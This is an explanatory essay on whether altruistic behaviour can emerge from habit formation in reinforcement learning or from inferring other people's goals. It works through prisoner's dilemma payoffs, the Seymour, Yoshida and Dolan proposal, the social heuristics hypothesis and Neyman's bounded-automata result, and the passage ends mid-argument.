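# Can altruistic behaviour emerge from efficient learning or from inference about others?

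## The question and the concepts behind it

Altruism usually means helping someone else in a way that leaves oneself worse off. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long found it hard to explain, because natural selection and learning from reward both seem to favour selfish behaviour. Much everyday help is easy to explain. A neighbour who lends a ladder may need to borrow one next month, and a shopkeeper who deals honestly earns a reputation that attracts customers. But people also help when neither reciprocity nor reputation can benefit them.

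*Why humans might help strangers* gives the examples of passengers who give up seats on a crowded train and donors who send money to people they will never meet. One can always suspect that somebody was watching, so experimenters try to rule this out with the one-shot anonymous encounter, in which participants interact with a partner they will not meet again and who cannot report on their conduct. In the simplest version, the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, brought together more than a hundred such experiments. In the experiment behind *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, the more altruistic participants gave up on average €4 of their €10, and nobody gave away all of it.

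In 2009 the neuroscientists Ben Seymour, Wako Yoshida and Ray Dolan proposed that altruistic behaviour needs no special explanation, because it follows from the way brains learn about rewards and about other people. Their proposal raises the question of whether efficient learning, or inference about others, can produce altruistic behaviour in an agent that starts with no concern for anyone else.

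### One encounter or many

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict between private and joint gain to four payoffs. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

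A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. If both players defect, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In a single round, cooperating with a partner who also cooperates gives up 2 and gains the partner 3, while cooperating with a partner who defects gives up 1 and gains the partner 4.

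A player who cared only about money would therefore never cooperate in a one-shot game, yet many people do. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran anonymous one-shot games with 1,993 participants. One game paid 800, 500, 200 and 20 units, roughly in proportion to 5, 3, 1 and 0. When participants played it as one of eight games, 38% of students and 40% of online workers cooperated. Among online workers who played only that game, 53% cooperated. Simple confusion is a poor explanation, since participants had to correctly answer eight questions about how choices determined payoffs before they could play.

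Most of these cooperators, however, expect their partner to cooperate too. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, participants also stated what they thought their partner would do. In the one-shot game, only 1.5% of decisions by the less altruistic participants and 2.8% by the more altruistic ones combined cooperation with an expectation of defection. Gächter and colleagues likewise found that people who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. This expectation doesn't make cooperation profitable, because a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. The cooperators' choice therefore still needs explaining, but it doesn't come from a willingness to help regardless of what the other person does. Cooperating is also not a fixed trait in most of them, since about two thirds of the students switched between cooperating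 and defecting across the eight games, while 8% cooperated in all of them.

Repeating the game can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. If there is a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects in every later round. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in each of the 10 expected rounds, or 30 in total. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the 9 expected rounds after it, or 14 in total. More generally, if p is the chance of another round, cooperation does better when 3/(1 − p) is larger than 5 + p/(1 − p), which with these payoffs means when p is above one half. Two entirely selfish players therefore have good reason to cooperate if another round is likely enough and each believes that the other will respond to defection by defecting.

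### Behaviour and motive

Whether cooperation in the one-shot game counts as altruism depends on what "altruism" means, and researchers use the word in several ways, often without saying which. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022) reviewed 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Some of the definitions they collected are based on the actor's intention, some on the act's costs and consequences, and some on what a society approves of. The same ordinary act can therefore be prosocial under one definition and not under another. For example, praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial if the test is intention, but not if the test is whether the friend gets any better.

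In experiments with money, the natural test of altruistic behaviour is its cost and consequences. By this test, an act is altruistic if it benefits another at a cost to the actor that no later return repays. Prosocial behaviour is the wider class of acts that benefit others, whether or not they also benefit the actor. It includes cooperation in the repeated game above. An other-regarding preference is one of the agent's own goals or rewards, rather than a kind of behaviour, and it depends on how others fare.

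People can have any of these without the others. In an example from Pfattheicher and colleagues, an employee who flatters a superior to win promotion behaves prosocially but has no altruistic aim. Someone who cooperates with a stranger out of routine behaves altruistically but may have no interest in the stranger's welfare. A parent may want a child to flourish for the child's own sake and still eventually receive more in return than they gave up to help.

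Inferring the preference from the behaviour is also difficult. The simplest other-regarding preference adds the partner's payoff, multiplied by some weight w, to one's own. With the payoffs in the table, a player who expects the partner to cooperate will then cooperate only if 3 + 3w exceeds 5, which requires a w above two thirds. A player who expects defection will cooperate if 5w exceeds 1 + w, which requires only a w above one quarter. So this preference predicts that people with a w between one quarter and two thirds will cooperate only when they expect their partner to defect, and hardly anyone does that in the experiments. Preferences for fairness or reciprocity can fit the data better, but standard versions of these do not easily explain a pattern that Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) found in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma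 experiments*. Their participants could cooperate by degrees, and a substantial group chose exactly 50% however large the benefit of cooperating was relative to its cost. In dictator games, giving falls when the dictator may also take money from the other player, according to *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2014), a re-analysis of Engel's data. This is easier to explain if people respond to what a situation seems to call for than if gifts simply reveal how much the dictator values the other's welfare.

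Philosophers usually define altruism by motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on altruism separates a broad sense, in which a mother bear defending her cubs counts, from a narrow one that requires acting for the other's sake. A companion entry, *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, makes the narrow sense more exact by distinguishing instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Wanting to go to Main Street because the espresso is good there is instrumental, whereas an ultimate desire does not come from reasoning about how to satisfy another desire. On the standard philosophical account, a person is altruistic only if they sometimes act on an ultimate desire for another's well-being.

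That account leaves open where the desire comes from, which is an awkward gap for a theory of learned altruism. Suppose reward has taught someone to want others to be happy, and they now want this without calculating the benefit to themselves. The desire is now ultimate, but its source is selfish. Piccinini and Schulz, whose 2019 framework the encyclopedia describes, count such desires as a "non-classical" kind of altruism, because people have them only as a result of having benefited from them. This classification seems sensible, and it means that a successful learning theory would explain where real concern for others comes from without having to deny that the concern is real.

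Biologists measure the cost of an act by its effect on the actor's lifetime number of surviving offspring. A disposition to cooperate could lose someone money in a particular anonymous game and still leave them with more surviving offspring, because they spend most of their life among acquaintances. An economist would call cooperating in that game altruistic, but a biologist would not.

### Learning what an action is worth

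Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, can learn to choose well from the rewards it experiences. The usual objective is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one time step. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Yoshida and Man (2025) state this objective for their simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

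Model-free learning pursues this aim by storing how well each action has paid, without representing why it paid. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps one number Q(s,a) for each action a in each situation, or state, s. After every action it revises the number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions available there. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what the action now appears to be worth and its stored value. The learning rate α sets how much of that error is added to the stored value.

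In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the stored values start at 0, α is 0.1, and γ is 0.9, representing the chance of another round. The first mutual cooperation brings a reward of 3, so the error is 3 and the value of cooperating rises to 0.3. In the second round the target is 3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 3.27, the error is 2.97, and the value rises to 0.597. After 300 rounds of unbroken cooperation the value is about 28.5, and it eventually settles at 30. If the learner also tries defection often enough, and treats a betrayed partner as a different state from a trusting one, the value of betraying a trusting partner settles at 14. These are the totals worked out earlier, and the learner reaches them without representing the partner's strategy or the rules of the game.

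Model-based learning reaches the same totals differently. The agent has an internal model of what each action leads to and uses it to look ahead and choose, much as in the calculation above. This takes far more work, particularly with people, because a good model of a partner has to include the partner's model of the agent. But it is more flexible. If the agent hears that the current round is the last, it can compare 5 with 3 immediately, whereas a stored value of 30 stays at 30 until new experience lowers it.

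Neuroscientists call an action a habit when it is chosen on its stored, or "cached", value, which does not change immediately when the outcome loses its worth. The devaluation test uses this delay to detect habits. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then feeds it that food until it wants no more (or makes the food sickening), and finally gives it access to the lever again while delivering nothing. A rat that chooses by looking ahead has no reason to press, because pressing leads to food it does not want. If it presses as before, it is acting on a cached value. Long practice with a reliable reward tends to shift control from looking ahead to habit. This saves effort, because an action that has been reliably rewarded for months mostly does not need its value recalculated every time.

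### Learning what other people are after

Interacting with other people involves uncertainty that choosing between levers does not. Under incomplete information, a player does not know the partner's aims, the payoffs, or whether the interaction will be repeated. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise beliefs as evidence comes in. The player multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

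Suppose half of all strangers are reliable and cooperate on 90% of first meetings, while the other half are opportunists who cooperate on 30%. The probability that a stranger is reliable and cooperates is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that a stranger is an opportunist and cooperates is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A stranger who cooperates therefore has a 0.45/0.60, or 75%, chance of being reliable. If opportunists also cooperated 90% of the time, seeing a stranger cooperate would leave that chance at 50%.

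Inverse reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to goals. It infers the rewards or goals that would explain observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and learns which actions to take. In its Bayesian form, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given that goal, multiplied by the prior probability of the goal. The main difficulty is that several goals usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a man on a bus gives his seat to an older woman. He may want her to be comfortable, want the other passengers' approval, or be getting off at the next stop. If he is still standing half an hour later, the last explanation can be ruled out. To distinguish between the other two, an onlooker would need to see what he does when nobody is watching, which is impossible. When the evidence cannot distinguish between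 goals, the inference depends on prior assumptions, and an observer may mistake a step towards the goal, such as another person's happiness, for the goal itself. This mistaken goal is called a surrogate goal.

### Three views and their disagreements

On the habit view, cooperation that is rewarded in repeated dealings becomes automatic and carries over into encounters where it is no longer rewarded. On the inference view, observers who see only part of an interaction conclude that helping others is the goal, and adopt that goal themselves. Seymour and his colleagues proposed both views, and allowed that people might also have some innate tendency to cooperate. The opposing view is that concern for others has to be among the agent's own rewards from the start. Yoshida and Man (Naoto Yoshida, not the Wako Yoshida of the 2009 paper) offer simulations in support of this view. Their agents learned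 to feed a hungry partner only when the partner's state counted towards the agent's own drive. Merely observing that the partner was hungry did not lead them to feed it.

All three views allow for cooperation between strangers, so observing it cannot decide between them. They differ over what should happen when conditions change. If one-shot cooperation is a habit, it ought to weaken when people stop to think, or when they play many anonymous games and learn that it loses money. A built-in concern for others gives no reason to expect that decline. The views also differ over how people learn from rewards that go to somebody else. Someone with a built-in concern should learn from another person's gain even when they gain nothing themselves, whereas a habit can form from one's own payoffs alone. The inference view makes a stronger claim about observation than the other two, because it holds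 that finding out what other people want can change what the observer wants. But the observer might equally well keep the same wants and use the knowledge to bargain better or exploit others.

Artificial agents allow a more direct test, because their designer knows exactly what the reward contains. If agents trained only on their own reward learn to help others, and in doing so give up reward that they never recover, then altruistic behaviour does not require a built-in concern for others. If they don't learn to help, that counts against the learning views only if the agents had the repeated interactions or partial observations from which altruism is supposed to emerge. A learning theory must also explain why exploiters or natural selection would not have eliminated helping that rests on habit or mistaken inference, since anyone clever enough could take advantage of it.

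## The view that altruism is a habit learned from cooperation that pays

Seymour, Yoshida and Dolan begin with a player who plans ahead and cares only about their own payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this player cooperates because doing so increases their total payoff. But if their partner is also planning, each player's expectations depend on what the other expects, and the reasoning could go on forever. Any real player has to stop at some point, and even planning a few steps deep is a lot of work to repeat in every round.

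After enough rounds of mutual cooperation, the player no longer needs to plan. Cooperating has brought 3 points each time, and a model-free learning system running alongside the planner has stored that result. As the stored value becomes reliable, it takes over from the planner, and the player keeps cooperating without looking ahead. The player loses nothing by this while the game continues. But when a situation triggers the habit and there are no later rounds, a planner would defect, whereas the habitual player cooperates, giving up 2 points so that the partner gains 3. The habitual player behaves altruistically without ever having cared about the partner's payoff.

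Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, point out that simple model-free algorithms predict falling cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas people tend to cooperate more over time. The algorithms predict this because defection is dominant in any single round, so something has to keep the player cooperating until the longer-run return arrives. Seymour and his colleagues think the planner usually does this, although they also cite simulations in which Q-learning reached cooperation without one. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that social norms, or the pleasure of gaining a good reputation, could also make cooperating rewarding early on.

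### When habits take over

The rule for the handover comes from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). The paper models an animal that estimates the value of each action both by planning and by looking up a cached value, then follows whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, because one new fact about what leads to what changes the value of every earlier action at once, whereas cached values change only gradually. But planning adds some error with each step the animal looks ahead, and looking up a cached value adds almost none. So planning should govern behaviour early in training, and habit should take over later if the reward is several steps away.

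This fits the results of devaluation tests, in which rats kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued if their training had been extensive, but not if it had been moderate. There were two exceptions. Entering the food tray, the last step before eating, stayed sensitive to the food's value even after long training, though Daw and his colleagues considered the evidence for this weaker. When rats could perform two different actions for two different foods, long training did not make either action habitual. The model reproduces the second result because spreading the animal's experience over more situations leaves each cached value uncertain for longer.

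It's unclear from these findings whether cooperation should become a habit. The reward for cooperating today may be many steps away, and each step depends on a guess about another person's thinking, so planning should be error-prone and people should rely on habit instead. But daily life also involves many partners and many possible actions, which makes it more like the task in which habits failed to form. Seymour and his colleagues reply that social life probably involves fairly few distinct kinds of interaction, and that habits can generalise across small differences within each kind. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. They also acknowledge that the evidence for habitual control of social behaviour was largely indirect. It included brain recordings and the finding that simple reinforcement learning models predict people's choices well in many economic games.

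### What triggers the habit

A habit needs a cue, a feature of the situation that triggers it. In an animal experiment, this might be a light that signals when pressing a lever will bring a reward. Seymour and his colleagues considered two possible cues in social life, the type of game and the identity of the partner.

Suppose a nurse works on a ward where staff swap shifts, and agreeing to a swap has always benefited her because colleagues return the favour. If the cue for her habit is the request for a swap, she will also agree when a temporary nurse asks on his last day, although he cannot return the favour. If the cue is instead one colleague, Maria, who has returned every favour, the nurse will also help Maria with things other than shifts, perhaps lending her a car in the week before Maria emigrates. But she will have no habit of helping the temporary nurse, and will have to think about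 whether to agree to his request.

Habits cued by the game and habits cued by the partner can both produce altruistic behaviour, but only the first kind can account for cooperation in a one-shot anonymous encounter, because nobody has a history with an unidentified stranger. A habit of swapping shifts with Maria, for example, gives no reason to cooperate with anyone else. The game cue must also be broad enough to include an unfamiliar game on a laboratory computer, and it must leave out the instruction that the players will not meet again. Seymour and his colleagues expect real habits to depend on both the game and the partner, which would make the theory more realistic but less able to explain cooperation between strangers.

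Gęsiarz and Crockett raise a related doubt about how far habits generalise. Researchers usually find that habits are tied to a particular action in a particular situation, and that motor habits carry over to new situations only to a limited extent. A habit of cooperating would need to carry over much more broadly. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, found that cooperation carries over from repeated games to one-shot ones, but Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that players may simply have learned to associate anonymous partners with good or bad feelings.

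### The price of telling encounters apart

Even a purely selfish agent might do well to rely on a coarse cue. Suppose that a share p of all encounters is repeated and the rest are one-shot, that the learner can't tell which is which, and that partners cooperate until someone defects. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating brings 30 in a repeated encounter and 3 in a one-shot encounter, while defecting brings 14 and 5. The average values are therefore:

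- cooperating: 30p + 3(1 − p)
- defecting: 14p + 5(1 − p)

Cooperating is better when 16p is larger than 2(1 − p), that is, when p is larger than 1/9. The threshold is low because defecting in a repeated encounter loses 16 points, while cooperating in a one-shot encounter loses only 2.

A learner who could tell the encounters apart would cooperate in the repeated ones and defect in the others, earning 30p + 5(1 − p). Above the threshold, this is 2(1 − p) more than the learner would earn by cooperating every time.

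| Share of encounters repeated | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tell them apart | Gain from telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | 7.25 | 11.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.3 | 13.1 | 27.5 | 0.2 |

When half of all encounters are repeated, thinking is not worthwhile if it uses resources worth more than 1 point per encounter, such as time or attention that the person could have used for something else.

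The conditions are harder to meet than the figure of 1/9 suggests. It is a share of encounters, and a repeated encounter lasts ten rounds on average, so at the threshold 5/9 of all the rounds a person plays belong to repeated encounters. The calculation also assumes that every partner starts by cooperating. If only half of them do, and the learner stops cooperating with anyone who defects, the threshold rises to 1/6. If only one partner in ten does, it rises to about 0.61. A habit of cooperating is therefore efficient only in a society where people already cooperate.

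Careful thought can also misjudge whether an encounter is repeated. Suppose that half of all encounters are repeated and that careful thought identifies the type correctly nine times out of ten. Correctly spotting one-shot encounters gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 points on average, but mistaking repeated encounters for one-shot ones loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 16 = 0.8. The net gain is only 0.1 points, before subtracting anything for the effort of thinking.

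### The social heuristics hypothesis

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues reached a similar view from experiments on fast and slow decisions. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, intuition favours whatever usually benefits people in daily life, while deliberation favours what benefits them in the case at hand. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* explains that people internalise strategies that have worked in the past and apply them automatically in similar-looking situations. If they stop to think about the details, they may override the automatic response. Most people's daily dealings involve repetition and reputation, so their intuitions should usually favour cooperation. But Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, note that people should intuitively defect if defecting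 benefits them in their interactions. The same holds for habits, and in the table above a learner with p below 1/9 would form a habit of defecting.

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, turned the hypothesis into an evolutionary model, which Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) later extended in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*. Agents in the model play two kinds of game. In a social dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. In a coordination game, which represents interactions with future consequences, each player earns b − c if both cooperate and nothing otherwise. A share p of games are coordination games. Each agent inherits an intuitive response and a limit on how much payoff it will give up to deliberate. In the basic version, agents can tell the two games apart only by deliberating.

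If other agents cooperate by intuition, cooperating gains b − c in coordination games and loses c in social dilemmas, so it is the better intuition when p exceeds c/b. The most an agent should then give up to deliberate is c(1 − p). This is the same calculation as above, where an agent loses 2 by cooperating with a cooperator in a one-shot game and the limit is 2(1 − p). But p > c/b only ensures that cooperative intuition is stable once it is common. Always defecting is also stable at any p, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating in a population of defectors. With b = 4 and c = 1, c/b is 0.25, but selection starts to favour the cooperative strategy only when p reaches about 0.3.

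In the basic model, deliberation serves only to avoid cooperating where it doesn't pay. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) examines this one-sided result in a broader model. Bear and colleagues themselves found an exception when they made intuition partly sensitive to the type of game. Some agents then defected by intuition when a situation looked like a social dilemma, and deliberation increased their cooperation by helping them recognise coordination games they had mistaken for social dilemmas.

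The habit view makes a narrower claim than the social heuristics hypothesis, although Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that habits could be the mechanism behind social heuristics. The habit view requires a value learned from the agent's own rewards, which should grow stronger with practice and should not change immediately when the outcome loses its worth. In the social heuristics hypothesis, intuitions may come from experience or from internalised cultural norms, and in the evolutionary models they are inherited. Gęsiarz and Crockett also separate habits from inborn reflexes, and both would count as intuition. So if people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly, that supports the social heuristics hypothesis, but it doesn't show that they have learned a habit.

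### Players who cannot count the rounds

Limited computation can also lead to cooperation without any habit. Suppose two selfish players with unlimited powers of reasoning know that their game will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither can gain anything later by cooperating, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect then too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. They should therefore never cooperate, although people in experiments often do.

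Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that this conclusion can fail if the complexity of the players' strategies is limited. The limit can be expressed using finite automata, which Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes as the simplest theoretical model of a computer. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. For example, an automaton with two states can cooperate until its partner defects and then defect in every later round.

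Against this two-state partner, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, while defecting only in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. But every round looks the same while the partner is cooperating, so an automaton can recognise the tenth only by entering a new state each round, which takes ten states. An automaton with nine states must either defect by the ninth round or return to an earlier state, in which case it keeps cooperating for as long as its partner does. If it first defects in the ninth round, it earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as for cooperating throughout, and defecting earlier earns less. So neither player can gain by abandoning cooperation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition, which is that the players have at least two states and fewer states than there are rounds.

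Neyman's result also covers players with enough memory to count the rounds. *Computer Science and Game Theory* states roughly that, in a game of n rounds where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, if both automata have between n^(1/k) and n^k states for some k, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. For k = 2, the automata have between √n and n² states, and each player averages more than 2.5.

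It is much less clear that this explains how people behave. An automaton that can count the rounds must be kept from doing so, and *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the usual way to do this is to make the pattern of play so intricate that following it uses up all the machine's states. A little noise would then destroy cooperation. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) likewise argues that the strategies are too complex to explain satisfactorily why people cooperate. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a simpler alternative, in which players may use as much memory as they like, but using it lowers their payoff. Even if this applies to only one player, there is an equilibrium in which that player copies the partner's previous move throughout, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. This seems closer to ordinary life, where one extra gain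 at the end is often not worth the trouble of counting the rounds.

Neyman's argument can explain why selfish people cooperate for most of a long game with a known end, but not why they cooperate with a stranger they will meet only once. A player needs no memory to recognise that the only round is also the last. We would still need something like a habit that carries over from other games to explain cooperation in that case.

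### Five predictions

Seymour and his colleagues derived five predictions from their account:

1. If a partner's identity can trigger the habit, cooperation should carry over to different games with the same person.
2. If the type of game can trigger it, cooperation should carry over to the same game with different people.
3. Cooperation should break down less towards the end of a long series of rounds than towards the end of a short one, because longer play builds a stronger habit.
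4. Incidental cues that accompanied cooperative or uncooperative partners in the past should influence how people play later. The paper cites existing evidence for this.
5. Watching other people play should affect how the observer plays afterwards, although it would be hard to tell whether the observer had copied an action or inferred a goal.

The first two are weak tests, because a planner could behave the same way. Someone who has learned that Maria is reliable has good reason to trust her in a new game, and someone who has met many cooperative strangers has good reason to expect cooperation from the next one. The third is a stronger test, because a selfish planner who knows which round is the last should defect in it, however long the game has been and however much they trust the partner. The fourth also distinguishes the views well if the cue is plainly irrelevant, such as the colour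 of the screen, although an emotional association could produce the same effect without a habit. The list omits the devaluation test, which would check whether people continue to cooperate after the reward they used to get for it has lost its value.

### Would a finer cue remove the error?

One objection is that the encounters in which the habit goes wrong have something in common, so a learner should be able to recognise them and stop cooperating. Seymour and his colleagues reply that a system with a separate rule for every exception, such as not cooperating in one-shot anonymous exchanges in large groups, would be cripplingly complex and would cope badly with anything new. A learner would lose less by occasionally cooperating without benefiting from it.

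Bear and colleagues give a stronger reply, that it may be better to ignore an informative cue even when attending to it takes no effort. When coordination games were common in their model, the agents who did best cooperated by intuition in every kind of game, even if their intuition could distinguish the games fairly well. The payoffs used above show why. If half of encounters are repeated, following a cue that is right with probability a gains a points on average by catching one-shot encounters and loses 8(1 − a) by misreading repeated ones. Following the cue raises the average payoff only if a is larger than 8/9, so an agent does better to ignore a cue that is right 85% of the time.

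Laboratory experiments are harder to explain this way, because the experimenter tells participants that the game is one-shot, and a participant who believes this has an almost perfect cue. The rule that Daw and colleagues proposed also implies that planning should be in control in an unfamiliar setting with clear instructions. Seymour and his colleagues can answer that a habit that works badly loses influence only as its predictions become unreliable, and that finding out they are unreliable takes experience. Suppose that a new participant brings stored values of 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting into a series of one-shot games with cooperative partners, and always chooses the action with the higher value. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of cooperating falls below 14 after nine games, and the participant then tries defecting for the first time. After 25 rounds of cooperation in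 total, the value of cooperating is below 5, and the participant never cooperates again. The exact numbers depend on the learning rate, but on any version of the habit view, cooperation should be common in someone's first few anonymous games and fade as they play more of them.

### Is a habit just a mistake?

Seymour and his colleagues argue that habitual cooperation with strangers comes from a learning system that is working as it should, since looking up a stored value is usually a better use of limited resources than working out each case. They therefore reject the objection that such cooperation is a miscalculation of self-interest, no more altruistic than leaving a tip by misreading the bill. They add that altruistic acts correlate with brain activity, which suggests that people are motivated to perform them rather than performing them by mistake.

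Their reply is convincing about the policy but less so about the individual act. A person who cooperates by habit when half of encounters are repeated, and who would lose 1.5 points by thinking, is doing the best they can overall. They still lose 2 points in each one-shot encounter, and might well regret it if someone pointed this out. Judged by the actor's loss and the act's consequences, this is still altruistic behaviour. But it does not come from an ultimate desire for the other person's well-being, because a cached value doesn't represent that well-being.

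There is some evidence that people give without regard to the result. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman in which the experimenter reduced a donation to a charity by whatever the participant gave, so the charity received the same amount regardless. Participants still gave away about 20% of their money. Economists call the satisfaction of giving "warm glow", and Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that it may be how the stored value of a habit feels. Rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want after long training, but not after moderate training. Crumpler and Grossman did not compare people with more and less practice at giving, so their experiment did not test whether giving depends on practice in the same way. Their participants may also have enjoyed giving, in which case the act had not lost its value to them and the experiment was not a devaluation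 test.

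## The view that altruism follows from inference about others

In the inference view, a newcomer to a group watches the people who do well there. If he sees them help their partners and sees that the partners are pleased, but doesn't see what the helpers later get in return, he may conclude that pleasing partners is the aim and adopt it himself.

This argument is different from a similar one about a player's doubts about his partner. A selfish player who can't tell whether he will meet the partner again, or whether the partner returns kindness, may do best to cooperate just in case. Both arguments depend on incomplete information, but the newcomer ends up wanting others to be happy, while the doubtful player still wants only what he wanted before and will defect once the doubt has gone.

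### Copying an act or inferring a goal

An observer can often tell who is successful, for instance from their wealth, but has more trouble seeing why, because cooperation mostly benefits people through trust and reputation, which build up slowly. Seymour and his colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from successful people.

One way to learn from others is imitation, in which the observer stores an action along with the situation that prompted it. The result is much like a habit, with the same possible cues, but it comes from someone else's experience. The other way is to look for subgoals, which are intermediate outcomes that reliably come before success. In cooperative dealings, the partner's welfare is a good candidate, because a contented partner is likely to cooperate again and contentment usually shows on people's faces.

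Imitation and goal inference lead to different behaviour when the usual act no longer has its usual effect. Suppose a new nurse notices that the most respected nurses on her ward always agree to swap shifts. If she imitates them, she will agree to a swap even when it would leave an exhausted colleague working two nights in a row. If she has inferred that the goal is her colleagues' happiness, she will talk him out of it. She may also take soup to a colleague who is ill, although she has never seen anyone there do so. Of the two, only goal inference could give her anything like an other-regarding preference.

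Artificial agents can generalise in this way. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recorded 300 people playing a cooking game in which they could pass onions to a partner who had further to walk for them. Passing an onion took time that the player could have spent earning points. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the players' rewards and had artificial agents maximise them. The agents learned the average generosity of the group they had observed and applied it in a new task, which they could not have done by copying movements alone.

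### What an onlooker cannot tell apart

Suppose an observer watches Anna play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and considers two explanations of her behaviour. Either she values her partner's welfare, or she values the future returns from keeping her partner's trust. The observer starts with a probability of 0.8 for the first explanation. Under either explanation, Anna should cooperate in about 90% of the middle rounds, but she has a reason to cooperate in the last round only if she values her partner's welfare.

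| What the observer sees | Probability if Anna values the partner's welfare | Probability if she values future returns | Observer's belief that she values the partner's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in mid-game | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Defection in the last round | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Cooperation in the last round | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

Seeing her cooperate in mid-game does not change the observer's belief, even over a hundred rounds. A single defection in the last round lowers it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, but only if the observer knows that it was the last round. Someone who sees only part of the interaction may not know this.

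The last row of the table matters if Seymour and his colleagues are also right about habits. A selfish player who has cooperated for so long that it has become automatic may cooperate in the last round too. An observer who hasn't considered this possibility will then become almost certain that the player cares about her partner.

The argument's weak point is the observer's starting probability. An observer who began at 0.2 would still be at 0.2 after a hundred mid-game rounds, and would go on thinking Anna selfish. Partial observation only preserves what observers already believe, so it doesn't by itself lead them to infer concern for others. The inference view therefore needs a reason why observers would lean towards concern from the outset. The most likely reason is that they can see the partner's pleasure but not the later returns, so the selfish explanation may never occur to them.

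An observer who saw the first few rounds of a relationship might also be able to tell selfish foresight from concern for the other player. *Game Theory of Mind* shows mathematically that a selfish player who anticipates what the other wants and will do can end up behaving identically to an unsophisticated player who finds the other's payoffs rewarding in themselves. Their behaviour matches only at equilibrium, once neither has any reason to change strategy, so an observer who arrived then could not tell them apart. Before that, the selfish player adjusts to what the partner does, while the altruistic one keeps to the same strategy. The paper used this kind of difference to study six people hunting in a computer maze, where two hunters could catch a stag together or each could catch a rabbit alone. A model in which people inferred their partner's strategy explained their moves better than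 one with a fixed strategy.

### When a means looks like an end

The observer's mistake can be large. With the payoffs from the earlier sections, the later rounds are worth an average of 0.9 × 30 = 27 points after a round of mutual cooperation, but 9 after a betrayal. A selfish player who understands the game therefore gains an average of 18 points in later rounds by keeping the partner content.

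Suppose an observer sees that contented partners are worth 18 points but doesn't see why, and assigns the 18 points to the contentment itself. In a one-shot game, this observer will value cooperating with a cooperative partner at 3 + 18 = 21 and defecting at 5, although the true values are 3 and 5. The observer's estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since any amount above 2 makes cooperation look better.

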